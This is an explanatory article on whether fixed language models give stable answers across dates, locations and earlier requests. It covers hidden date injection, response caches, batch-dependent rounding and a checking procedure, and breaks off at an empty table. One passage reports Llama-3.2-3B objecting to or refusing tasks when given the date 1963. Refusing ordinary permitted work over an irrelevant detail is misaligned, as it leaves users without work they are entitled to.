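# Testing whether a fixed language model gives stable answers across time, location and earlier responses

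## Why fixed weights and separate requests should give stable answers

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own servers, and researchers usually reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get text back. A request is a single call to the API, including all its text and settings. A model's answers are stable if the same request gives each possible answer the same probability, regardless of when or where someone sends it and what they asked before. Most research with these models takes stability for granted. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) calls stability over time "time invariance" and describes it as an implicit assumption of many studies that examine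 language models or use them as tools. There is a good argument for assuming stability, but it depends on five premises, each of which can fail.

### How a model produces an answer

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Training ends before the public uses the model, and answering a question does not change the weights. The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given a sequence of tokens, it uses its weights to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In a step called sampling, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the sequence and repeats the computation. This sequence is called the context, and it includes the user's question, any hidden instructions from the provider, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the answer so far.

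The temperature setting controls how random each draw is. If a token has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability is pᵢ^(1/T), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, each one token long, with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.84 and 0.16, and at temperature 2 they become 0.60 and 0.40. The University of New Mexico's teaching series on language models describes this effect as sharpening the distribution at low temperatures and flattening it at high ones. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the most probable token, which here is A.

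The answer distribution collects all this in one expression:

P(answer | weights, context, decoding settings, serving stack)

Decoding settings are the temperature and related settings, such as top_p and top_k, which exclude improbable tokens from sampling. The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the model for users. The probability of one exact text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the context and the tokens before it. The probability that the model answers "A" is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that a reader would score as A. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and for those the sum includes every line of reasoning that ends in A.

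Tschisgale and Wulff define the distribution nearly the same way, conditional on the model version, the settings, the user's prompt and any hidden prompt. Their list omits the serving stack, which belongs there because the same weights can yield slightly different probabilities when the hardware rounds its sums differently.

### The five premises

The argument for stability runs as follows.

1. The weights are the same for every request.
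2. The whole context is the same, including the parts that the user cannot see.
3. No state passes from one request to another.
4. The decoding settings are the same.
5. The computation is the same.

Therefore the answers are independent draws from one distribution.

Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 hold constant everything to the right of the bar in the expression above, so every request has the same distribution. Premise 3 makes the draws independent, which means that, given the shared distribution, the answer to one request carries no information about the answer to the next. Independence also needs fresh random numbers for each request. Some providers let the user fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Cohere, a model provider, documents that the same seed in consecutive requests produces the same text, so a hundred such requests provide only one independent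 draw.

The expression has no term for the date, the user's city or the previous question. These can affect an answer only through the terms it does have, for instance if the provider inserts today's date into the context. So if answers in the evening differ systematically from those in the morning, at least one premise is false, although the difference alone does not show which. Stable answers are weaker evidence that the premises are true, because a premise can be false without visible effect. For example, a provider might replace its hardware and leave every probability almost unchanged.

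### What the user can check

The user writes the visible part of the context and can confirm, byte for byte, that it did not change. The rest of premise 2 is harder to confirm. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of closed models, whose weights the provider does not release, run with a hidden and undocumented system prompt in chat interfaces. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the provider places before the user's first words. An API request usually gives the user more control, but the user still cannot prove that the provider added nothing.

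Whether Premise 1 holds depends on the model name a study uses. A snapshot is a model version that the provider says it will not change, while an alias is a name that the provider may later point to a different version. On OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, one user asked when the alias `gpt-4o` had started to point to the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Anyone who had collected data under the alias would have needed that date to know which version they had tested. In its 2025 *Models overview*, Anthropic said it typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. A study that used an alias both before and after such a move would have compared two model versions.

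A date in a model's name used to be a fairly reliable sign of a snapshot, but users now have to look up whether a name is a snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, though neither has a date, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists `gpt-5.6` as an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, the only snapshot listed, which is also undated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single undated name for the newer flagship.

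Even with a snapshot, users have to trust the provider that the weights stay the same. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. OpenAI makes a weaker promise. It writes that snapshots let users "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behaviour remains consistent, which describes the purpose of a snapshot without mentioning weights. Users can read the model name returned with an answer but cannot inspect the weights, so they can look for signs of an undisclosed change only in the answers. Michaelov and colleagues argue that reliable research on closed models would need a choice of exact version, lasting access to old versions, and some assurance that both are trustworthy. They know of no provider that offers all three. Anthropic's policy comes close on the choice of version, but every one of its model IDs has a retirement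 date, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

The documentation is clear on premise 3. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes that interface as stateless by default. A developer who wants the model to consider an earlier exchange must include it in the new request. OpenAI can also store the history through its Conversations API or a parameter that names the previous response, and Anthropic can do so through a trial feature called message threads. Users can make sure that their own code leaves these features off. However, some consumer chat products adapt to a user's past interactions by design.

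Stored answers can also carry state between requests, though less obviously. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes prompt caching from response caching. With prompt caching, the provider saves its processing of the input but still generates a new answer, which is harmless. With response caching, a server returns a saved answer to a repeated question, so the answers match perfectly whether or not the model is stable. Lin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had not built response caching into their services, but that software between the researcher and the provider may do it.

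Premise 4 used to be the easiest to secure, because the user could set the temperature and record it. Some newer models don't allow this. OpenRouter, a reseller, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top_p and top_k, and a contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* says that reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters. Users of these models have to trust the provider to keep the decoding settings constant.

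Users can see almost none of what premise 5 covers. Michaelov and colleagues point out that providers rarely disclose their hardware, their software versions or the numerical precision at which they run the weights. Anthropic's guarantee covers the weights but not the systems around them. The company warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly. Because sampling logic is part of decoding as well as serving, the warning also applies to premise 4.

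Researchers with enough computing power can check all five premises for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can run a known version, which Michaelov and colleagues call fixed by definition, and control the prompt, the settings and the machine. For closed models, Michaelov and colleagues conclude that evaluation is sound only in principle, provided that someone solves the problem of versions.

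### Same text, same answer, same distribution

Saying that a model "gave the same answer" can mean three things. Two responses can match word for word. They can differ in wording but give the same answer, as "A" and "I would choose A" do under any sensible scoring rule. Or they can come from the same distribution, in which case neither the text nor the answer has to match. The five premises imply only that the responses come from the same distribution, and stability means only that.

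A fixed model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and nothing about it changes between two runs. Both runs give A with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both give B with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so they agree with probability 0.58. A researcher who asks once in March and once in June therefore has a 42% chance of getting different answers, even though the model hasn't changed.

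Two independent draws from the same distribution agree with probability Σpᵢ², the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. This is 0.82 when two answers have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 0.50 when they are equally likely, so draws agree much more often when one answer is far more likely than the others.

Checking whether one answer from each occasion matches the other is a poor way to detect change. If the distribution moves from p to q between the two occasions, the chance of a match is Σpᵢqᵢ. Suppose there are two possible answers, and answer A has a probability of 0.7 on the first occasion. The chance of a match is 0.58 if that probability stays the same, 0.50 if it falls to 0.5, and 0.66 if it rises to 0.9. The rise therefore makes a match more likely than no change would. Detecting a change in the distribution requires comparing how often each answer occurs under each condition,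 which takes more than one answer from each.

Setting the temperature to 0 turns the 70/30 split in the example into A every time, but it hides how strongly the model favours A. The model always returns A whether its probabilities are 51/49 or 99/1, yet a tiny shift in those probabilities could flip every answer in the first case and would change none in the second. A temperature of 0 also does not guarantee identical text. Anthropic's *Method*, the reference entry for the parameter, warns that results will not be fully deterministic even at that setting.

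### Human respondents

Psychologists have long asked the same people the same questions twice. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) defines test-retest reliability as the stability of scores when the same entity takes the same instrument on separate occasions. For the Big Five Inventory-2, a well-validated personality questionnaire, the paper gives coefficients of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks. This coefficient is a correlation across many people, and it is high when those who scored above others the first time do so again. It falls short of 1 partly because someone may be tired or in a noisy room on one of the two days. People may also remember an earlier answer and repeat it for consistency, and nobody can return them to the state they were in before the first question.

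If the weights are fixed and requests are separate, sending a model a new request removes mood, fatigue and memory as sources of variation. Sampling, rounding and silent updates could disturb the result instead. In the 2026 workflow paper, Lin concludes that repeating a test serves a different purpose for a stateless model, which is to measure its response variance, the scatter that random generation produces for a given input. Since one model is one respondent, its repeated answers to a single question yield no correlation across respondents, so a coefficient of 0.8 for a questionnaire and an agreement rate of 58% for a model are not on the same scale.

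When a researcher gives a model fifty questionnaire items in one conversation, each answer becomes part of the context for the next, and the model's output tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers. Lin's 2027 review treats this consistency as a property of how the text is generated, not as evidence of an underlying trait. Sending each item in a separate request avoids the problem because the model can't see its earlier answers.

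### Why claims about models depend on stability

Researchers report that a model favours saving more lives, scores high on agreeableness, or solves 63% of a set of problems. In each case, they are describing a feature of an answer distribution and treating it as a property of the model, which makes sense only if the model has a single answer distribution.

Suppose the probability of A were 0.7 by day and 0.5 by night. A thousand daytime answers would give a precise estimate of 0.7, but a colleague who repeated the work at night would fail to reproduce it. Sampling evenly around the clock would give 0.6, which matches neither the daytime nor the nighttime probability. Tschisgale and Wulff describe both failures and stress that extra samples do not fix the second, because the average becomes more precise but still depends on the sampling schedule. They later reported daily and weekly rhythms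 in the scores of a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o.

Random scatter limits how strongly a score can correlate with an outcome, even when nothing drifts. By a standard result in psychometrics, the correlation between a measure and anything it ought to predict cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. In Lin's example, an inventory with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with a perfectly measured outcome. Running each question more times reduces this random error but does not correct for a shift in the distribution of answers.

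Stable answers through an API are evidence about the whole system under one set of conditions, but they do not by themselves show that the weights produce the stability. A closed service may wrap the language model in hidden prompts, filters and other components, and a user cannot separate their effects from the model's own. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

### Wording and contradiction

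Critics of research on models' values and personalities often cite answers that change with the wording or format of a question. Lin describes work by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Other studies in the same review found that trivial format changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Psychometricians test for sensitivity to wording with parallel forms, which are different versions of a question that ought to mean the same thing. A different wording is a different context, so premise 2 does not hold and the argument for stability does not apply. A model could always answer A to one wording and B to the other, and its answers would still be stable across time and location.

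Contradictory answers to different questions can also be stable. Lin cites models that agree both with "I am an extrovert" and with "I am an introvert". These models lack internal consistency, which requires that answers to several questions about one trait fit together. But the distribution of answers to each question may still be steady. A model that agrees with both statements in every request, all year, is completely stable on those questions. The contradiction is a serious problem for anyone who wants to attribute a personality to the model, but repeating the questions next month will not expose it.

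## Keeping time, location and earlier answers out of the request

A model's weights hold no record of when or where a request was sent, or of what the user asked earlier. If any of these affects the answers, either software wrote it into the context, which breaks the second of the five premises, or it changed how the servers did the computation. The context is easier to control than the computation because it is text, and a user can often find out what is in it.

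### How a date gets into the context

A model has no clock. It learned from text full of dates, so it can name a plausible year when asked, but the probabilities behind that guess are the same every day. To give today's date reliably, it needs to receive the date as text. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), a study of how models handle the passing of time, put timestamps in the messages. In a simpler variant, the host system also calculated the time elapsed and stated it in the messages, for example as "2 minutes passed".

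The date most often enters a request through the system prompt. Many open-weight models come with a chat template, which is code that arranges the user's messages into the single text the model receives. Some templates read the computer's clock and write the date above the user's first message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured the effect of this date in *The Date You Didn't Set*. They ran six open-weight models at temperature 0 on 96 questions from each of four benchmarks. They repeated the test under nine dates between 2024 and 2026 and changed nothing else. The table gives averages over all pairs of dates.

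| Model | Where the template gets the date | Questions that switched between right and wrong | Answers whose text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Clock | 8.0% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed at 26 July 2024 unless other software supplies one | 6.3% | 68% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Clock | 15.9% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Clock, unless the user writes a system prompt | 5.9% | 69% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Clock, unless the user writes a system prompt | 2.7% | 38% |
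| gpt-oss-20B | Clock | 9.5% | 81% |

Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of the questions. One question that switched was to find the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic modulo 2. Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered x = 1 when the prompt was dated 12 February 2025, but answered that there were no zeros when it was dated 10 February.

Total scores changed by a median of 2.3 percentage points, much less than individual answers did, because most of the switches cancelled out. On a set of programming problems, 20.5% of SmolLM3's answers switched, while its score changed by 3.5 points. Comparing only the totals from two days would miss most of the change, so it is better to compare the answers question by question.

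Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models under every date of 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst date averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.75 points on mathematics problems solved step by step. These gaps compare the extremes of a whole year, so two ordinary days would differ less. The larger gap for mathematics fits the way models generate text, because a date that changes one early token can change the rest of the solution.

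The dates mostly affected questions on which the model was already unsure. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen answer had an average probability of 84% on questions where the choice stayed the same all year and 42% on questions where it changed. At temperature 0, a small change in probability can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, so the number of changed answers does not show how far the probabilities moved. Measuring that requires sampling many answers at a higher temperature or reading the probabilities directly.

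### Dates that the provider adds

A model's context can contain the current date even when the request is sent through an API. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent requests to a snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with an empty system prompt, and the model could state the current date. Qwen3 did the same through the reseller OpenRouter, without tools or internet access, although its own template contains no date. Since the weights cannot contain the date of a request sent after training, the provider must have added it.

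They then tested GPT-5.1 on three sets of multiple-choice questions every day from 3 to 9 December 2025, at temperature 0. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, varied by up to 4%, or about eight questions. They attribute the variation between days to the date. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because they ran each test twice a day and got the same score both times. But the servers or their software could also have changed overnight, and this experiment cannot distinguish such a change from an effect of the date. The experiments on open-weight models avoid this problem because the researchers set the date themselves.

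Tools can also bring the date into the context. A developer can let the model call outside software, such as a web search or a clock, and the output becomes part of the context. Search results reveal the date indirectly, since they include recent news and the pages behind them change. However, a model may not use a tool it is offered. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map, offered six models a tool that returns the current date but did not instruct them to call it. With reasoning switched off, five models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time.

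Some questions have answers that should change with the date, and stating a date can greatly affect how a model answers them. With a plain system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the outdated answer to 6% of one group of questions about Vietnamese wards. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, before the reform, every model tested gave only the outdated answer to 80% to 100% of them. A study of stability should avoid such questions or keep them separate, because an answer that is correct one month may be wrong the next.

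### Removing or fixing the date

With an open-weight model, the user can remove the date or set it to a constant. Llama's template takes the date from a parameter, `date_string`. Granite's and Mistral's templates omit the date if the user writes a system prompt, and the user can edit the other templates. When Zahran and colleagues held the date and the rest of the set-up constant, repeated runs gave the same text byte for byte. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to delete the date and leave the rest of the template unchanged. Without a date, each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice sets fell within the range they had seen across the year.

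Either method keeps the context constant, but a score obtained with a fixed date still depends on which date the researcher picked. Zahran and colleagues found no date that was generally good or bad. Any given date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. They therefore recommend reporting the date next to the random seed. None of the eleven widely used evaluation programs they examined fixes the date by default. Of the 16 conference papers they read that had run models with clock-reading templates, none stated the date used in its prompts, though 13 named the type of graphics processor.

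If the provider adds the date, the user cannot delete it. Comparisons of locations or of earlier questions can still be fair if the researcher sends all the requests on the same calendar date, well away from midnight. A comparison of March with June can't separate the effect of the date from the effects of anything else that might have changed. Writing the same date into every question partly helps. In the *ViAdminShift* tests, an "as of" date in the question generally had a stronger effect than today's date in the system prompt. However, the hidden date is still in the context and now contradicts the visible one. Repeating the study on an open-weight model with different stated dates at least shows how much a date can change the answers to those questions.

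The timing of a difference can also help identify its cause. If answers at 9 a.m. differ from answers at 3 p.m. on the same day, a timestamp that includes the hour could explain the difference, but a date alone could not, because it is the same at both times.

### The "winter break" test of December 2023

The best-known claim about dates and language models came from an informal experiment. In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers or leaving work unfinished. OpenAI's ChatGPT account replied on 8 December that the company had not updated the model since 11 November (Science Times, 2023). Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December, and that a December date in the system prompt led it to do the same.

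Rob Lynch, a developer, used the API to test whether the month stated in the prompt affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers (quoted in Willison, 2023). He wrote two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December, and sent the same programming task 477 times with each. The answers averaged 4,298 characters with the May prompt and 4,086 with the December prompt, about 5% fewer. A t-test, which compares two averages against the scatter in the data, gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that a difference this large would be extremely rare if the date had no effect.

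Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, said in a post quoted by Science Times that he could not reproduce Lynch's result at N = 240. He added that the t-test was the wrong method because it assumes a normal distribution (a bell curve), which the answer lengths did not follow. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reported that Arawjo then used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. However, TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reported that others had independently reproduced the result.

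Arawjo's statistical objection is weaker than his failure to reproduce the result. With 477 answers in each group, the average lengths vary in a nearly normal way even if the individual lengths do not, unless a few answers are extremely long. Based on Lynch's figures, the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the true difference were 212 characters, a t-test on the replication's 240 answers per month would detect it about 96% of the time. If Arawjo meant 240 answers in all, the test would detect it only about 74% of the time, and failing to detect it would not be surprising.

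Even a reproducible difference would not have shown that the model writes shorter answers in winter, because Lynch compared only one May prompt with one December prompt, on a single task. The later experiments found that almost any change of date alters the output, so separating the effect of winter from the effect of a different string of characters would take many dates from each season. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had such data for accuracy. Across 27 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between accuracy and the day of the year had a median of 0.02 and ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, so there was no common seasonal trend. They did not test GPT-4 Turbo or the length of programming answers, so Lynch's measurement remains unexplained. The month can still affect particular models for no obvious reason. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates shifted the output of Llama-3.2-3B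 about five times as much as a typical date did.

### How a location gets into the context

An API request comes from an IP address, a number that identifies the sender's internet connection and often reveals the country or city. The server needs this address to send back the answer. The model never receives it, because its only input is the tokens in the context. The address could affect the context only if the provider's software looked up the location and wrote it there, or used it to choose search results.

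Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for hidden locations in the models and APIs they examined and found no evidence of any. In a small experiment, they also wrote different user locations into the system prompt of Llama 3.1 8B and gave it MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Accuracy varied about as much as it did with the date, where the best and worst days differed by 2.1 percentage points. So a stated location can change answers to questions that have nothing to do with geography, even if providers rarely add one.

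Consumer apps have more reason than an API to add a location, since people ask them about the weather and nearby shops. In an API, location is most likely to enter through a search tool. Some search tools accept the user's approximate location, and even without it, a search engine may rank pages differently for different countries. A researcher who wants to exclude location should switch search off. If the study needs search, they should set the same location for every request and save the search results.

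Location can also change the visible part of the request. Software on a laptop in Germany may write a number as 3,5 where a laptop in Britain writes 3.5, or put the day and month in a different order. An app may translate its built-in instructions into the language of the phone. A question in German is a different context from the same question in English, even if the translation is good, so a difference between the answers is an effect of language rather than location. The simplest way to avoid these differences is to save the request once as a file and send a copy from each place.

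Time zones can make a date effect look like a location effect. If a chat template takes the date from the researcher's own computer, requests sent at the same moment from Tokyo and Los Angeles will carry different dates for about two thirds of the day. Setting both computers to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) removes this difference. Requests from different regions may also reach different hardware or even a different version of the model, and controlling the text does not prevent this.

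### How earlier answers get into the context

An earlier answer can affect a later one only if some system keeps it and passes it on. In an ordinary conversation, the app or the user's program does this by sending the whole exchange again with each new message, and the model processes it as if for the first time.

Programmers often do the same by accident. A typical script keeps a list of messages, adds each question and answer to it, and sends the whole list every time. If the script does not empty the list between questions, the fiftieth request also contains the previous forty-nine questions and their answers. Stored threads, such as those in OpenAI's Conversations API, have the same effect, but the request contains only an identifier for the earlier messages, which the provider then fetches. A program can prevent this by building a new message list for every question and leaving out any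 conversation or previous-response identifier.

Memory features in chat apps carry information from one conversation to the next. The app saves facts about the user, or searches old chats for relevant passages, and adds them to the context of a new chat. It also adds any custom instructions the user has written to every chat. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model different contexts. Researchers who have to study a chat app should use new accounts with memory and custom instructions switched off, and check that the settings stay off.

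Earlier text in the context can strongly affect later answers. Researchers often place worked examples before a question, which is called few-shot prompting. These examples work like earlier turns, except that the researcher wrote them. Zahran and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2022 in which changing only the order of the examples could lower accuracy from near the best then known to the level of guessing.

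Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated their date experiment with five examples before each question, hoping the examples would steady the answers. Averaged over all models and multiple-choice sets, the gap between the best and worst date fell only slightly, from 2.52 points to 2.27. Individual models changed more, and in both directions. On the 198 GPQA questions, the same examples reduced the gap for Gemma 3 27B from eight questions to three but increased it for Llama 3.1 70B from seven to eleven. A researcher therefore can't assume that earlier turns are harmless in one model because they were harmless in another.

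Averaging over conversations can also hide a model's dependence on its earlier answers. For example, a model might answer A or B to a first question with equal probability, then answer A to a second question with probability 0.9 if its first answer was A and 0.5 if it was B. Over many conversations, its second answer would be A in 70% of cases, the same as for a model that answers A with probability 0.7 whatever its first answer was. A researcher can tell the two models apart only by grouping the second answers according to the first.

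### Prompt caches and response caches

Providers use prompt caches, which store the results of processing an input, to save time on long texts. For each token, a model computes intermediate numbers that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same thousand tokens, the server can reuse the first request's numbers for those tokens in the second. It still has to process the remaining text, compute the probabilities and draw a new answer. Apart from small rounding differences, the answer distribution is the same as without the cache, and the cache passes no information about the first answer to the second request.

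A server with a response cache returns the stored answer to a repeated request without running the model. Some caches also return a stored answer to a question that is only similar to an earlier one.

A response cache makes a model look more stable than it is. In the earlier example of a 70/30 split between A and B, two independent answers agree 58% of the time. If a cache supplies half of the repeat answers, agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 79%.

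The same cache can also make an unchanged model appear to change. Suppose the cache empties every midnight. The first request of each day draws a new answer, and all the others that day repeat it. For any two consecutive days, there is then a 42% chance that one day's results will be 100% A and the other's 100% B. A researcher who does not know about the cache would think the model's answers had completely reversed overnight.

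Researchers can check for a response cache by sending the same request twice at a normal temperature. The request should ask for something long and arbitrary, such as a paragraph about an invented town, because two independent answers will then almost never match word for word. If the answers do match, the cause is either a response cache or a fixed random seed. The check does not work at temperature 0, because a stable model should usually produce identical text at that setting. Adding a random number to each request would defeat most caches, but it also changes the context, so researchers who do this should draw the numbers the same way under every condition to avoid biasing the comparison.

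### A procedure for checking the request

The following steps test each route in turn. A researcher should run them before collecting data and repeat them during a long study, since a provider can change its software at any time.

1. Use the API instead of a chat app, which gives the user less control over the context. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) illustrates the risk of using an app. Its researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 the same questions every day in a chat interface, and also asked for the date and for its knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training text ends. It usually gave January 2026 as the cutoff, but on six days in September it gave the end of August 2026. On those days its comments were also longer, averaging 82.5 against 71.0 on the study's measure, and its average score for proposed reforms fell from 3.67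 to 3.41. The researchers suspect that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. They warn that a model's own statement of its cutoff is unreliable, but without that daily question they would have had no sign of the change except the answers themselves.

2. Save every request exactly as it leaves the computer, and compute its hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. Two requests with the same hash are, for all practical purposes, identical. The researcher should hash the final message after any software library has added its own settings, leaving out the secret key that identifies the account. Lin also recommends keeping the raw outputs, the query date and the code. With an open-weight model, it is best to save the text after the chat template has run. Zahran and colleagues found the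 value of this in the stored logs of a public leaderboard. Prompts from a run on 27 September 2024 contained the date 26 July 2024, which nobody could have worked out from the day of the run.

3. Compare the number of input tokens. Many APIs return this count with each answer. If it changes while the hash of the request stays the same, something on the server has changed, perhaps a hidden instruction. A constant count is weaker evidence, because one date can replace another without changing the number of tokens, and a provider may leave hidden text out of the count.

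4. Ask for the date and the place. Each question should go in its own request, with search and other tools off. A correct date is strong evidence that the context contains it. A wrong date does not prove the opposite, since a template may insert an old one, as Llama 3.1's does. For location, the researcher should send the same question in the same language from at least two countries. If the answers follow the sender, the context probably contains a location. A single correct guess proves little, because the model may have inferred the country from the language or spelling.

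5. Plant a code word. The first request tells the model to remember a random string, such as ten letters chosen by a computer. The second, sent separately, asks what the string was. A correct answer shows that information passed between the requests, since nobody could guess ten random letters. Some memory features take time to save information, so it is worth asking again after an hour and after a day. The researcher should also put both messages in one conversation, to confirm that the model will repeat the string when it can see it. If information leaked in 5% of cases, sixty attempts with different strings would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

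6. Vary the previous question. A system could fail to reveal a code word and still let an earlier exchange affect its answers. To test for this directly, the researcher sends one of two different questions, chosen at random, just before each question of interest. All of them go in separate requests from the same account. If requests are independent, the answers to the question of interest should follow the same distribution whichever question came first.

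7. Add a date or earlier turns on purpose. If a study finds no effect of time, this step shows whether it could have found one. A strong version asks a question whose answer depends on the date and states a false date, as in the tests on Vietnamese wards. It confirms that a date in that position affects the answers. A weaker version keeps the study's own questions and number of repetitions, and changes only the stated date or adds an earlier question and answer. If that makes no measurable difference, then either the questions are insensitive to such changes or the study is too small to detect them.

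The choice of date in the last step matters because different dates affect different models. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates, including dates centuries away. Giving Llama-3.2-3B the date 1 July 1963 lowered its score on an instruction-following test by 18.8 percentage points, largely because its output contained objections to the date or refusals to answer. The same kind of search found no date that significantly lowered the accuracy of SmolLM3, Granite, Mistral or gpt-oss.

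## How rounding and server load change answers from the same weights

Two identical requests to a model with the same weights can produce different text at temperature 0, because the server may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is processing, which changes during the day. The fifth premise, that the computation is the same for every request, is therefore false on most servers.

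### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In a format that keeps three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250, because the computer rounds 1,253.4 to three digits. The rounding error depends on the sizes of the numbers being added, so the order of addition can change the total. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0, because 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros) is so large that adding 0.1 doesn't change the stored value. But 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) gives 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first. These examples come from Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. He also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

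Language models often run in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding each to 1 in turn gives exactly 1, because each is too small to change the total. A model performs a huge number of such sums for every token it generates.

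### How other people's requests change the order

To save time, a server computes several requests together in a batch. The work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), where small programs called kernels divide it among many cores. In a large batch, a kernel can give each core whole sums to add up. In a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then combine the subtotals. Xin, Feng and colleagues point out in *Detent* (2026) that the serving software also chooses between kernels according to batch size. These differences can change the last digits of the results, although no text passes from one user's request to another's.

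Batch size depends on the load, meaning how many people are using the server. A request may share a GPU with dozens of others at a busy hour and with only a few at night. Batch size follows the time of day only loosely, since a provider can add servers when traffic rises.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects, as the main cause, a common explanation for different answers at temperature 0, which Yuan and colleagues also give. In this explanation, GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results to a shared total as they finish. But repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time, even though many cores were working at once. Computing a model's output also does not normally use atomic adds, the operation that adds results in order of arrival. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore return the same answers.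 But a user controls only their own requests, so to that user the answers vary unpredictably. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and hardware deliberately, so their measurements do not depend on which explanation is right.

Location and earlier questions can also affect rounding. Requests from different places may reach different hardware, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that even successive requests from one user are likely to go to different GPUs. An earlier question can affect rounding through the prompt cache. Xin and colleagues explain that when a server reuses cached results, it processes fewer tokens of the new request at once. This groups the sums differently and can change the wording of the answer.

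### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct because Queens is part of New York City, so a tester who scored only the city of birth would have recorded the same answer every time.

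The company then replaced the usual kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. Nothing else had changed, so this is strong evidence that batch size had caused the differences.

### A near tie between two tokens

Rounding errors are tiny, so they can only change the choice at temperature 0 when two tokens are almost equally probable. A model first gives each token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If only two tokens matter, the probability of the first is

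1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the first token's logit minus the second's, and T is the temperature. Suppose the first token leads by 0.004, and a different order of addition shifts the gap by 0.01, to −0.006.

| Temperature | Probability of the first token before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
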